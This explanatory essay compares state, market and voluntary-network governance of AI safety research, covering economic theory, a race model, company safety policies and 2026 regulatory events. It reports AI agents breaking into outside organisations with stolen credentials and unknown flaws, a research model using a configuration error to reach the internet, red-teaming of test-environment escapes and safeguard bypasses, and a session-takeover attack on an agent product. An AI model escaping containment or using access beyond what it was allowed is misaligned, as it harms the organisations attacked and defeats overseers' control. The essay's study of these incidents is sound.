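# State, market or voluntary network: who should govern AI safety research, and who can be trusted with the power

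## What does it mean for a state, a market or a network to govern AI safety research?

AI safety research is the work of finding out whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems are dangerous and making them less so. Most of it concerns large models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, images and code and can then write, solve problems and operate other software. Some researchers run evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a disease more contagious. Others work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend. Others develop tools for monitoring a model once people are using it. Still others work on security, which means protecting the model itself, especially its weights, the long list of numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy and run elsewhere.

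A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. They employ many of the people who study the models' dangers, own the computers that much of this research runs on, and earn money when the models sell. Drug companies also run trials of their own products, but a public agency reviews the results and can refuse a licence. The equivalent arrangement for AI is still in dispute. States could run it, as could firms under market pressure, voluntary networks of researchers and institutions, or some mixture of these.

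### Five decisions

People who disagree about who should govern AI safety research are often answering different questions, so it helps to break the issue into five decisions.

Someone has to pay for AI safety research, including computing time, which can cost more than the researchers. Someone also sets the agenda, deciding, for example, whether the money goes to tests for biological weapons or to the slower work of understanding how a model arrives at its answers. Someone controls access to the models. Outsiders who use a model through its public website see only its output, and the safeguards on the public version may hide what the model can do. Serious testing often requires a version without those safeguards, or access to the weights and internal records, which are on the developer's computers. Someone other than the developer has to check the results, because a developer has an obvious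 interest in judging its own work favourably. Finally, someone may have the power to stop a release.

The five powers can be split among different bodies. A government can pay for a study and let a university choose the subject. A developer can let outsiders test its model but keep a veto over what they publish. Some splits leave a power nearly useless. For example, an official who can stop a release but never sees test results has little basis for deciding when to stop one.

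### Markets, hierarchies and networks

The vocabulary for comparing arrangements comes from economics. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, described governance as the means to "infuse order, thereby to mitigate conflict and realize mutual gain". He started from a puzzle Ronald Coase posed in 1937. If prices coordinate production so well, why do firms exist, and why does a company make some things itself, under managers' orders, and buy others? The answer is transaction costs, the expense of finding a partner, writing a contract, policing it and haggling when circumstances change.

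Williamson distinguishes markets from hierarchies by how strongly each relies on incentives, command and the courts. In a market, incentives are strong because each party keeps what it earns, command is weak because neither party can give the other orders, and the courts can enforce the contract. In a hierarchy, incentives are weak because people work for a salary, command is strong because a common boss directs them, and the organisation settles its internal disputes itself. Hybrids, such as long-term contracts with built-in safeguards, lie between the two.

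Which mode works better depends on what is being exchanged. For a standard product that many firms could supply, a simple market contract is usually enough. Such a contract works less well when one side invests in something that is useful only to the other. Twenty firms may have bid at the start, but the two parties now depend on each other, and their contract can't cover everything that might happen. When a large surprise comes, each has a reason to demand better terms from the other, and putting both under one management becomes more advantageous. By 2006 economists had run more than 800 empirical tests of this theory, and Williamson says the results broadly support it.

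The theory developed from the study of how firms decide what to make and what to buy, but a state, unlike a firm, can compel people who never signed a contract. Williamson thought economists had made too little use of his approach in designing public agencies, so applying it to states is consistent with his view, but those 800 tests do not settle whether a ministry should run AI evaluations.

Williamson's analysis of mergers applies fairly well to a state taking over an AI laboratory, because it doesn't depend on the buyer being a company. He concluded that a firm can't get the best of both modes by buying another, leaving it to work exactly as before, and stepping in only when necessary, because that plan rests on promises nobody can enforce. The new owner controls the accounts and can declare an emergency whenever one is convenient, while the managers of the acquired firm, who no longer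 own its equipment, may take less care of it. A state that promised to intervene in a laboratory only when danger demanded it would face much the same problem.

In 1990 the sociologist Walter Powell added a third mode, the network. *Neither Market nor Hierarchy* presents networks as a distinct and workable form of economic organisation based on reciprocal communication and exchange, with examples from craft trades, high technology and regional economies. Members help each other because they expect help later, not because they are ordered to or paid for each favour, and they keep track of who has behaved well. Medieval merchants in Cairo, for example, reported to each other on their overseas agents and jointly punished those who behaved badly.

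Ronfeldt (2016), in *Organizational forms compared*, compares eighteen such schemes with his own and quotes Powell's view that network members "forego the right to pursue their own interests at the expense of others". He doubts that this is unique to networks, or that trust is, since every form of organisation needs some trust. He seems right, since a developer that sends an unreleased model to a government laboratory is also trusting that laboratory. The firmer distinction is that a network has no superior who can settle disputes between members. Its sanctions are damage to a member's reputation and, at worst, exclusion.

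The political scientist Elinor Ostrom did much to develop a related but distinct idea, the polycentric system, which has many centres of decision that are formally independent of each other. Some may be governments with full legal powers, and the centres may compete, sign contracts or go to court as well as cooperate. Whether such a system works has to be investigated case by case. In the 1970s American reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones because they thought so many separate forces must be wasteful. Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods and found no case where the large centralised force did better across their measures. For radio communication and crime laboratories, however, metropolitan areas with only a few providers were more efficient.

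A similar split is plausible for AI. Secure facilities for dangerous tests are expensive, so it might make sense to have only a few, but many independent researchers could help interpret the results. The analogy is limited because a badly run police department mostly harms its own town, while a dangerous model can do damage in any country with an internet connection.

Williamson also complained that policy analysts compare real markets, with all their failures, to imaginary governments that have none. He proposed presuming that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place at a net gain, after counting the costs of the change. The presumption fails if unfair obstacles protect the existing arrangement. This test favours the status quo, which is a drawback in AI safety research, where the status quo is a few years old and very little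 of it was chosen deliberately. But the test requires advocates of the state, the market and the network to explain how their preferred arrangement would work with real officials, firms and volunteers.

### Five terms

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients bear a loss that neither the developer nor its customers agreed to cover. Coase pointed out that if bargaining cost nothing, everyone affected would strike a deal in advance, and he meant this as a reason to study the real costs of bargaining. Patients, for example, cannot negotiate with a software company they have never heard of.

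A *public good* is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who do not pay. A published method for catching a model that deceives its users is a public good. If a company keeps the method to itself, it becomes closer to what economists call a toll good, like a seat in a half-empty theatre. Another user would still cost nothing, but the company can keep people out.

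The *principal-agent problem* arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different aims and knows more about what is happening. A minister who relies on a developer's account of its own tests has this problem, and so does a voter who relies on the minister.

*Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. A developer that expects the government to pay for the damage from a disaster has less reason to spend money preventing one.

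*Legitimacy* can mean either a body's right to make binding decisions (the normative sense) or the public's belief that it has that right (the sociological sense). The two are easy to confuse, but a popular tyrant has legitimacy only in the sociological sense.

Much of the argument over AI governance arises because the institutions with legitimacy tend not to be the ones with technical knowledge. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman describe a democratic gap and a technical gap. The democratic gap is that developers decide every day which risks to accept, though no public has authorised them to make these choices about values. The technical gap is that governments have the authority but lack the knowledge to turn "make AI safe" into a workable test. The essay recommends private verifiers that compete under government licence. This is an advocate's case,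 since Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation behind the newsletter that published the essay, but readers can accept its account of the two gaps without accepting the recommendation.

### One test under three modes

Suppose someone wants to know whether a newly trained model could help attack computer networks. Testers build a practice network, cut off from the internet, with the kinds of weaknesses that real companies have. They give the model ordinary hacking tools and a goal, such as copying a file from a protected machine, and record how far it gets without human help. They repeat this many times because a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on another. They also need a version of the model that does not refuse such requests, because refusals would hide what it is able to do.

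The technical work can be identical in all three modes. What differs is the chain of people around it.

| | State | Market | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the test | A public agency, under a law that covers every developer | A large customer, an insurer or the developer itself | Nobody can order it; developers and researchers agree on a shared test |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or the developer through a fee | The developer, which passes the cost on in its prices | Members and donors, through grants, lent staff and free computing time |
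| Who sees the result | The agency and perhaps the security services; the public sees what they publish | The developer, and anyone to whom it chooses to show the report | The members, and often the public after a delay for repairs |
| Who can act on it | The agency can delay or forbid the release | Customers can leave and insurers can charge more; only the developer can cancel the release | Members can warn others, share defences and exclude the developer; only the developer can cancel the release |

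Suppose the model breaks into the practice network in three attempts out of ten. A state agency can block its release even if that hurts the developer's profits, and it can hold the developer's rivals to the same rule. Voluntary standards bind only those who opt in, as Hadfield and Freedman note, so a universal minimum also protects careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. But this works only if the agency interprets the result correctly. A model that succeeds three times in ten against an undefended network may pose little threat to a well-guarded bank but a serious one to a small clinic. The same government may also employ its own hackers, who would want the model for themselves.

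In the market version, the testing firm has spent months learning the developer's systems, and that knowledge is worth little anywhere else. The developer would also lose months by switching testers. This is the mutual dependence that Williamson described, and it gives a tester that hopes for next year's contract a motive to soften its verdict. The bank that asked for the report will look at the danger to itself, and the clinic has no say. On the other hand, a firm that invents a faster or more revealing test can make money from it, which a salaried official cannot. The insurer's role is weaker than it seems because, according to Hadfield and Freedman, insurers cannot price AI risk until the law is clear about who is liable for harm, so even the market version needs a state.

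A network would probably spread the news fastest. Its testers can tell the people who maintain the vulnerable software within days, across borders and without waiting for a ministry's clearance. But the developer gave them access to the model voluntarily, and they know it may refuse next time if their report embarrasses it. The network also can't threaten a developer that never joined with a loss of standing among its members.

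Real arrangements often combine state, market and network. A law could require the test, leave the developer to hire the tester, and rely on a professional network for the method. American stockbroking already has a similar mix, in which a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency. We learn little about such a system by calling it "private" or "public" unless we also ask about each of the five decisions separately.

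### Who does what in late 2026

Safety teams inside the frontier developers have the closest access to the models. Their employers pay them, set their priorities and usually decide whether to release a model.

Two public bodies do much of the outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, evaluates advanced models and funds researchers elsewhere. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, and focuses on capabilities that affect national security, such as hacking. Both depend heavily on agreements with the companies for access.

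Independent evaluators, such as the Californian non-profit METR, test models and publish much of what they find, on terms they negotiate with each developer. Universities train most of the field's researchers and can pursue questions with no commercial use, but usually with less computing power and more limited access to models than company teams have. Philanthropic funders, the best known of which is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), pay for a large part of the work outside companies and governments. Their grants shape the research agenda but don't give them the power to make a developer open its systems to researchers or delay a launch.

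## How much safety research will competing companies do on their own?

Frontier developers already fund a good deal of safety research, often for commercial reasons, and have some advantages that a university or ministry would struggle to match.

AI companies' most obvious advantage in safety research is money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Most of that won't go to safety, but investors' money also pays for the computers that safety teams use and for sought-after specialists. The companies also have information that outsiders lack, including logs of how people use the models, reports of failures, and the data and methods that shaped each model's behaviour, according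 to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025).

Markets also reward safety that customers can observe. A bank that sends its clients' records to a model wants to know that nobody can steal them, so a company can win the bank's business by getting better at protecting data. But the bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that wouldn't help a stranger make a poison.

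### A study that no company buys

Suppose a study would show how to catch a model that deceives its users. It costs $10 million and, once published, is worth $6 million to each of three competing companies. A company that paid for the study alone would lose $4 million, so none of them does. The study is worth $18 million to the three together, $8 million more than it costs. If they split the cost equally, each would gain about $2.7 million.

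They may still fail to share the cost. If two of them pay 5 each, each gains 1 after paying, while the third pays nothing and gains 6. Each would rather be the third company, and if all of them wait for the others to pay, nobody commissions the study. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give this free riding as a reason to expect markets to provide too little AI safety. The company that takes a precaution bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit.

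The problem would go away if the study were worth 11 to the largest company, which would then buy it alone while the others benefited for free. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this exception for powerful states, but it applies equally to a dominant developer. A company might also pay for the study if it could keep the results secret and gain an advantage worth more than 10. The study would then protect the users of one company instead of three, and the other two companies might each spend another 10 to repeat it.

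The figure of 18 also leaves out externalities. If the study would spare the public losses of 100, no company has a reason to count those losses unless it faces pressure from customers, the law or its own conscience. Liability for harm is meant to create that pressure, but a company can't pay more than it has.

Some safety research also improves the product, so companies have a commercial reason to do it. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. We should expect companies to do plenty of this research, but much less of the kind that mainly protects other people.

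### What companies publish

Strauss and colleagues provide the best evidence here on that prediction. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model check to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received credit for its share of the authors.

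By this count, companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, 16% against 12%. Across all the generative AI papers, those from companies also averaged more citations, 78 against 22 for those from universities. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. Competition has not stopped companies from doing safety research that others find useful.

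The choice of subjects is less encouraging. Company safety papers concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Only 4% of all company papers dealt with a group of high-risk subjects that includes medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medical settings, while universities published 53 on each. On accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, companies published 24 papers and universities 28, even though universities published more than twice as many papers overall. This may be because customers notice when a model gives them wrong answers, but may never find out that somebody else used it to spread misinformation.

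Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps to commercial incentives and to a school of thought that prioritizes extreme future dangers. Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the universities have no models to sell and devoted only 6% of their papers to the same subjects. Lack of access to company records probably accounts for some of that. The count omits at least one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, as well as research that companies don't publish. It ends in March 2025, well before the incidents of 2026.

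The decline in published research between 2023 and 2024 does fit the public-good problem closely. It was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. If so, some of the knowledge that rivals could once use for free is now available only inside the company.

### A model of the race

Companies would free ride even if they were in no hurry. A race gives them another reason to neglect safety, because time spent on precautions may let a rival finish first.

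*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this problem in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

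A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI first and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI first, the team receives *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*. Beating a rival is worth *s × e* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more than the rival's. The expected gain is therefore *εse/µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the reduction adds a risk *ε* of disaster, so the expected loss is *ε/n*. Teams keep reducing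 safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s = µ/(en)*. The chance of disaster is then *1 − µ/(en)*, or zero once *µ* is at least *en*.

The other cases need more algebra but follow the same logic. With *µ* set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
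| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Danger rises with the number of teams throughout the table, and it falls as enmity falls. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, a closer race is more dangerous. A leader that is ahead by *∆* can maintain a safety level of at most *∆/e* (up to a maximum of 1), because if it took more precautions, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake.

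Extra teams can lower the risk rather than raise it when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and the best of many teams is seldom weak.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that every precaution slows a team down. As *µ* rises, talent matters more relative to cutting corners, and the danger falls in every version of the model. If customers refused to buy unsafe systems, precautions could even help a team win. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, so no team can have a small accident, learn from it and slow down. The teams can't make binding agreements either. Relaxing any of these assumptions could improve the outlook.

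The model is also too optimistic because it assumes a disaster would wipe out everything each team could have gained, which gives the teams a strong reason to avoid one. A real developer might bear only a small part of the damage it caused.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a later paper that allows for repeated choices, examines when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. At every moment each firm chooses a speed, from a complete pause to a full race, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the firms are equally capable, they both pause if they are only a little beyond what is safe, but race if they are far beyond it. Self-interest can therefore lead firms to hold back, provided they start early enough.

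*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. This is the opposite of the earlier result on information, probably because firms in a long race can respond to each other. A firm has a reason to slow down if it can see its rival doing so, but if it can't see, it may suspect that the rival is still racing.

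There is little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind pushed participants towards unsafe choices, broadly as the models predict. But the data did not support the preregistered comparison between levels of risk, and the participants, unlike companies, had no safety department, shareholders or reputation to protect.

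### A race to the top

Competition could also raise standards. If one company adopts a visible precaution, its rivals may copy it to avoid looking careless to customers, recruits and legislators. Anthropic hoped for this in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised stricter safeguards for any model that reached defined levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

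Rivals followed Anthropic in adopting safety policies. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months and that some companies installed similar filters to block help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such policies and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

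The safety policies the companies copied, however, were fairly cheap. Anthropic says it could put its current safeguards in place alone at reasonable cost, but may not be able to do the same for more capable models. It cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that attempted that level of protection alone would pay far more than one that wrote a safety policy, and its rivals would have less reason to follow.

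### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy. Earlier versions committed it to pause development if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and the required safeguards weren't ready. The new version has no such general commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

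Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change with an argument close to the racing model. If careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an unnamed executive said more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

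Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic hasn't yet matched their precautions. The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy still has an appendix on competitors.

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second version extended this exception to cases where a rival was on course to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits,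 partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk.

They also warn that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks, and other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They add that if no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. The argument about careless rivals could also justify almost any release, since there will nearly always be a careless rival. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

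### The pauses of 2026

Within months, companies were pausing anyway. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier. The AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

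Other companies soon disclosed their own incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar case, and in September Google said that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Google made this public only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, which suggests that the market's reward for safety depends heavily on outsiders finding out about such incidents.

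In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) try to escape from its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

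On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

The motives behind these decisions are hard to separate, and their mix seems to differ from case to case. Pressure from rivals is clearest in the February policy change, since Anthropic gave it as a reason. Regulation mattered in that case mainly because it was absent. Anthropic complained that governments had moved slowly and that the political climate was hostile to new rules.

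OpenAI's September pause looks more like a repair, because its containment had failed and another escape could have harmed more outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that since July the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Someone at OpenAI was probably thinking about lawsuits and new laws, but the company's published explanation concerns security. OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons to halt the release. It said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, and businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions.

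Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for a company acting on its own judgement. No accident forced it, and Amodei did not describe the kind of clear lead that would have required a delay under the February policy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from his essay in which he says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The decision was also commercially awkward, because Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks and its share price had already dipped below the initial price of $83.

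Even so, the market seems to have limited how far Anthropic would go. Along with the delay, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. But Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors' demands and the fear of falling behind. Amodei's desire for regulation probably played a part too. In the same essay, he called for mandatory testing and for rules that would block the training or release of models whose safety hadn't kept up with their abilities, and such rules would also slow his rivals.

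The pauses weaken the claim that a company in a race can never pause on its own, but they were short. OpenAI lost 11 days of training. Anthropic's six-week delay is a more serious sacrifice when rivals are only a few months behind, and Amodei said the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. No company has yet shown that it would stop for longer than its lead over its rivals, and since February Anthropic has declined to promise that it would.

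## What can states do that markets and networks cannot, and where do they fail?

Google disclosed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper asked, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop if its rivals continue. A state can act without a company's goodwill. It can demand answers, forbid a release, fund research through taxes, share secrets that no company could lawfully gather, and apply its rules to unwilling firms. In 2026 governments began to demand answers in earnest, but they made little use of the power to stop a release.

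### Demanding answers

The European Union's AI Act is the fullest Western attempt to give a public authority these powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the office can request documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

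The office sent its first formal requests in late August. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office now expected developers to have their paperwork ready. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which matters because employees may know things that their employer leaves out of its answers.

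After their agents broke into other organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents. The office found these insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A voluntary network would have had to rely on what the companies offered.

On 6 November the Commission went back to both companies with more specific questions: how many incidents had occurred, which of them happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her officials had learned of some from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that companies sometimes don't know what their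 own agents are doing.

If she is right, compulsory disclosure has a limit that bigger fines won't remove, because a company can't hand over records that nobody kept. Anthropic could find its own break-ins only because it had stored records of its old test runs. A disclosure law would therefore do more good if it also specified what developers must log.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but some states have acted. California has required the largest developers to publish their safety policies since January 2026, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The federal government opposes new AI rules, but it can still use existing law to question executives. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The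 Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents about possibly unfair or deceptive practices.

The FTC's approach may leave a gap, though. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in August that the agency's AI cases had focused on companies whose marketing promised more than their products delivered (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). A developer that advertised safeguards it didn't have would be an obvious target, but it would be harder to bring a case against one that was candid about selling a dangerous model.

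### Stopping a release

Under the AI Act, if a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself and then require changes. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded reporters on 11 September. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over particular incidents.

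No recall or fine against a frontier developer had become public by early December. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but this seems to refer to the requests for information. In November, Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a possible next step for the Commission.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act therefore doesn't apply to the test environments. The Commission evidently reads its powers more broadly, since Virkkunen treats reporting such incidents as an obligation. Until someone settles the question, the EU's strongest power may apply only from the day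 of release, which is too late to deal with agents that escape during training.

American officials have fewer powers. The June 2026 order made pre-release review voluntary, so a developer can decline it. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September in response to its own researchers.

States can act quickly when they choose to. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country within a day or so. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The case concerned privacy, and ChatGPT stayed available elsewhere, but it shows that a large developer will obey a regulator it can't persuade. No government has yet used such a power to stop a frontier model over the risk of a catastrophe.

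### Paying for research that nobody can sell

A government can use taxes to pay for a study like the $10 million one that no company would buy alone, and publish the result for everyone.

Britain has done the most visible work of this kind. Its AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. The first round of grants supported 60 projects in eight countries. Much of this is basic research with no obvious customer, such as mathematical work on whether people can supervise a system more capable than they are.

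The institute's annual budget is small compared with the industry it is meant to check, at roughly a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. National governments also have their own reason to free ride, because developers and governments everywhere can use the findings that British taxpayers pay for.

Public money can also arrive late. The EU postponed a plan to spend €30 billion on seven AI computing centres because member states needed longer to complete their budget procedures, according to a Politico report relayed by 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Those centres are mainly meant to help European industry catch up. Finland and Estonia made a request more relevant to safety, asking for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un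 plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary wanted a team of independent evaluators with security clearance. These requests suggest that the three governments think Europe doesn't yet have enough independent evaluation capacity.

### Sharing secrets

To stop a model from helping someone build a nuclear weapon, a developer has to know which answers would help. Much of that knowledge is classified, and a company that tried to work it out alone might break the law or produce a dangerous document. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, already has the knowledge and gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one, such as a student's question about reactors. Anthropic used the list to build an automatic filter and reported in August 2025 that the filter was about 96% accurate in early tests.

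No market or open network could have supplied that list. But secrecy also prevents independent researchers from fully checking the filter, so they have to trust the agency and the company, both of which would like the project to look successful.

### Firms that refuse to join

The EU offers developers a voluntary code of practice as a convenient way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. In a purely voluntary system, Meta would then have had no obligations, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements by some other route. The White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, binds only the companies that signed it and has no enforcement mechanism.

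A law's reach still depends on borders. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that companies tend to look for permissive jurisdictions, and that governments have not cooperated to stop them. He cites a 2024 United Nations count in which only seven countries were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred were party to none.

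The size of the European market makes up for some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, but they answered the Commission's questions because they want European customers. A developer that had no European sales and gave its model away for anyone to download would have much less to lose.

### Who has the experts, and who has the right of entry

Some governments now have much of the technical knowledge that Hadfield and Freedman found lacking. By the end of 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models' success rate on beginner-level hacking tasks had risen from about a tenth to about half in under two years. Testers had also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get help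 with biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

Developers have found such work useful. OpenAI said in September 2025 that American government testers had discovered a way to take over a user's session with ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. The attack combined two previously unknown flaws and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The company also gave the British institute versions of its systems that the public could not use, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

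But OpenAI chose to provide that access. The British institute has no legal right to demand a model, and the American centre also relies on agreements, so both have reason to worry about whether a company will invite them back. This dependence hasn't made the British testers timid, since they reported breaking every safeguard they tried. But a company that sets the terms of access can still influence what they test and when. OpenAI and Microsoft also contribute to the Alignment Project, which is a sensible way to get more research done but does little to make a public body independent.

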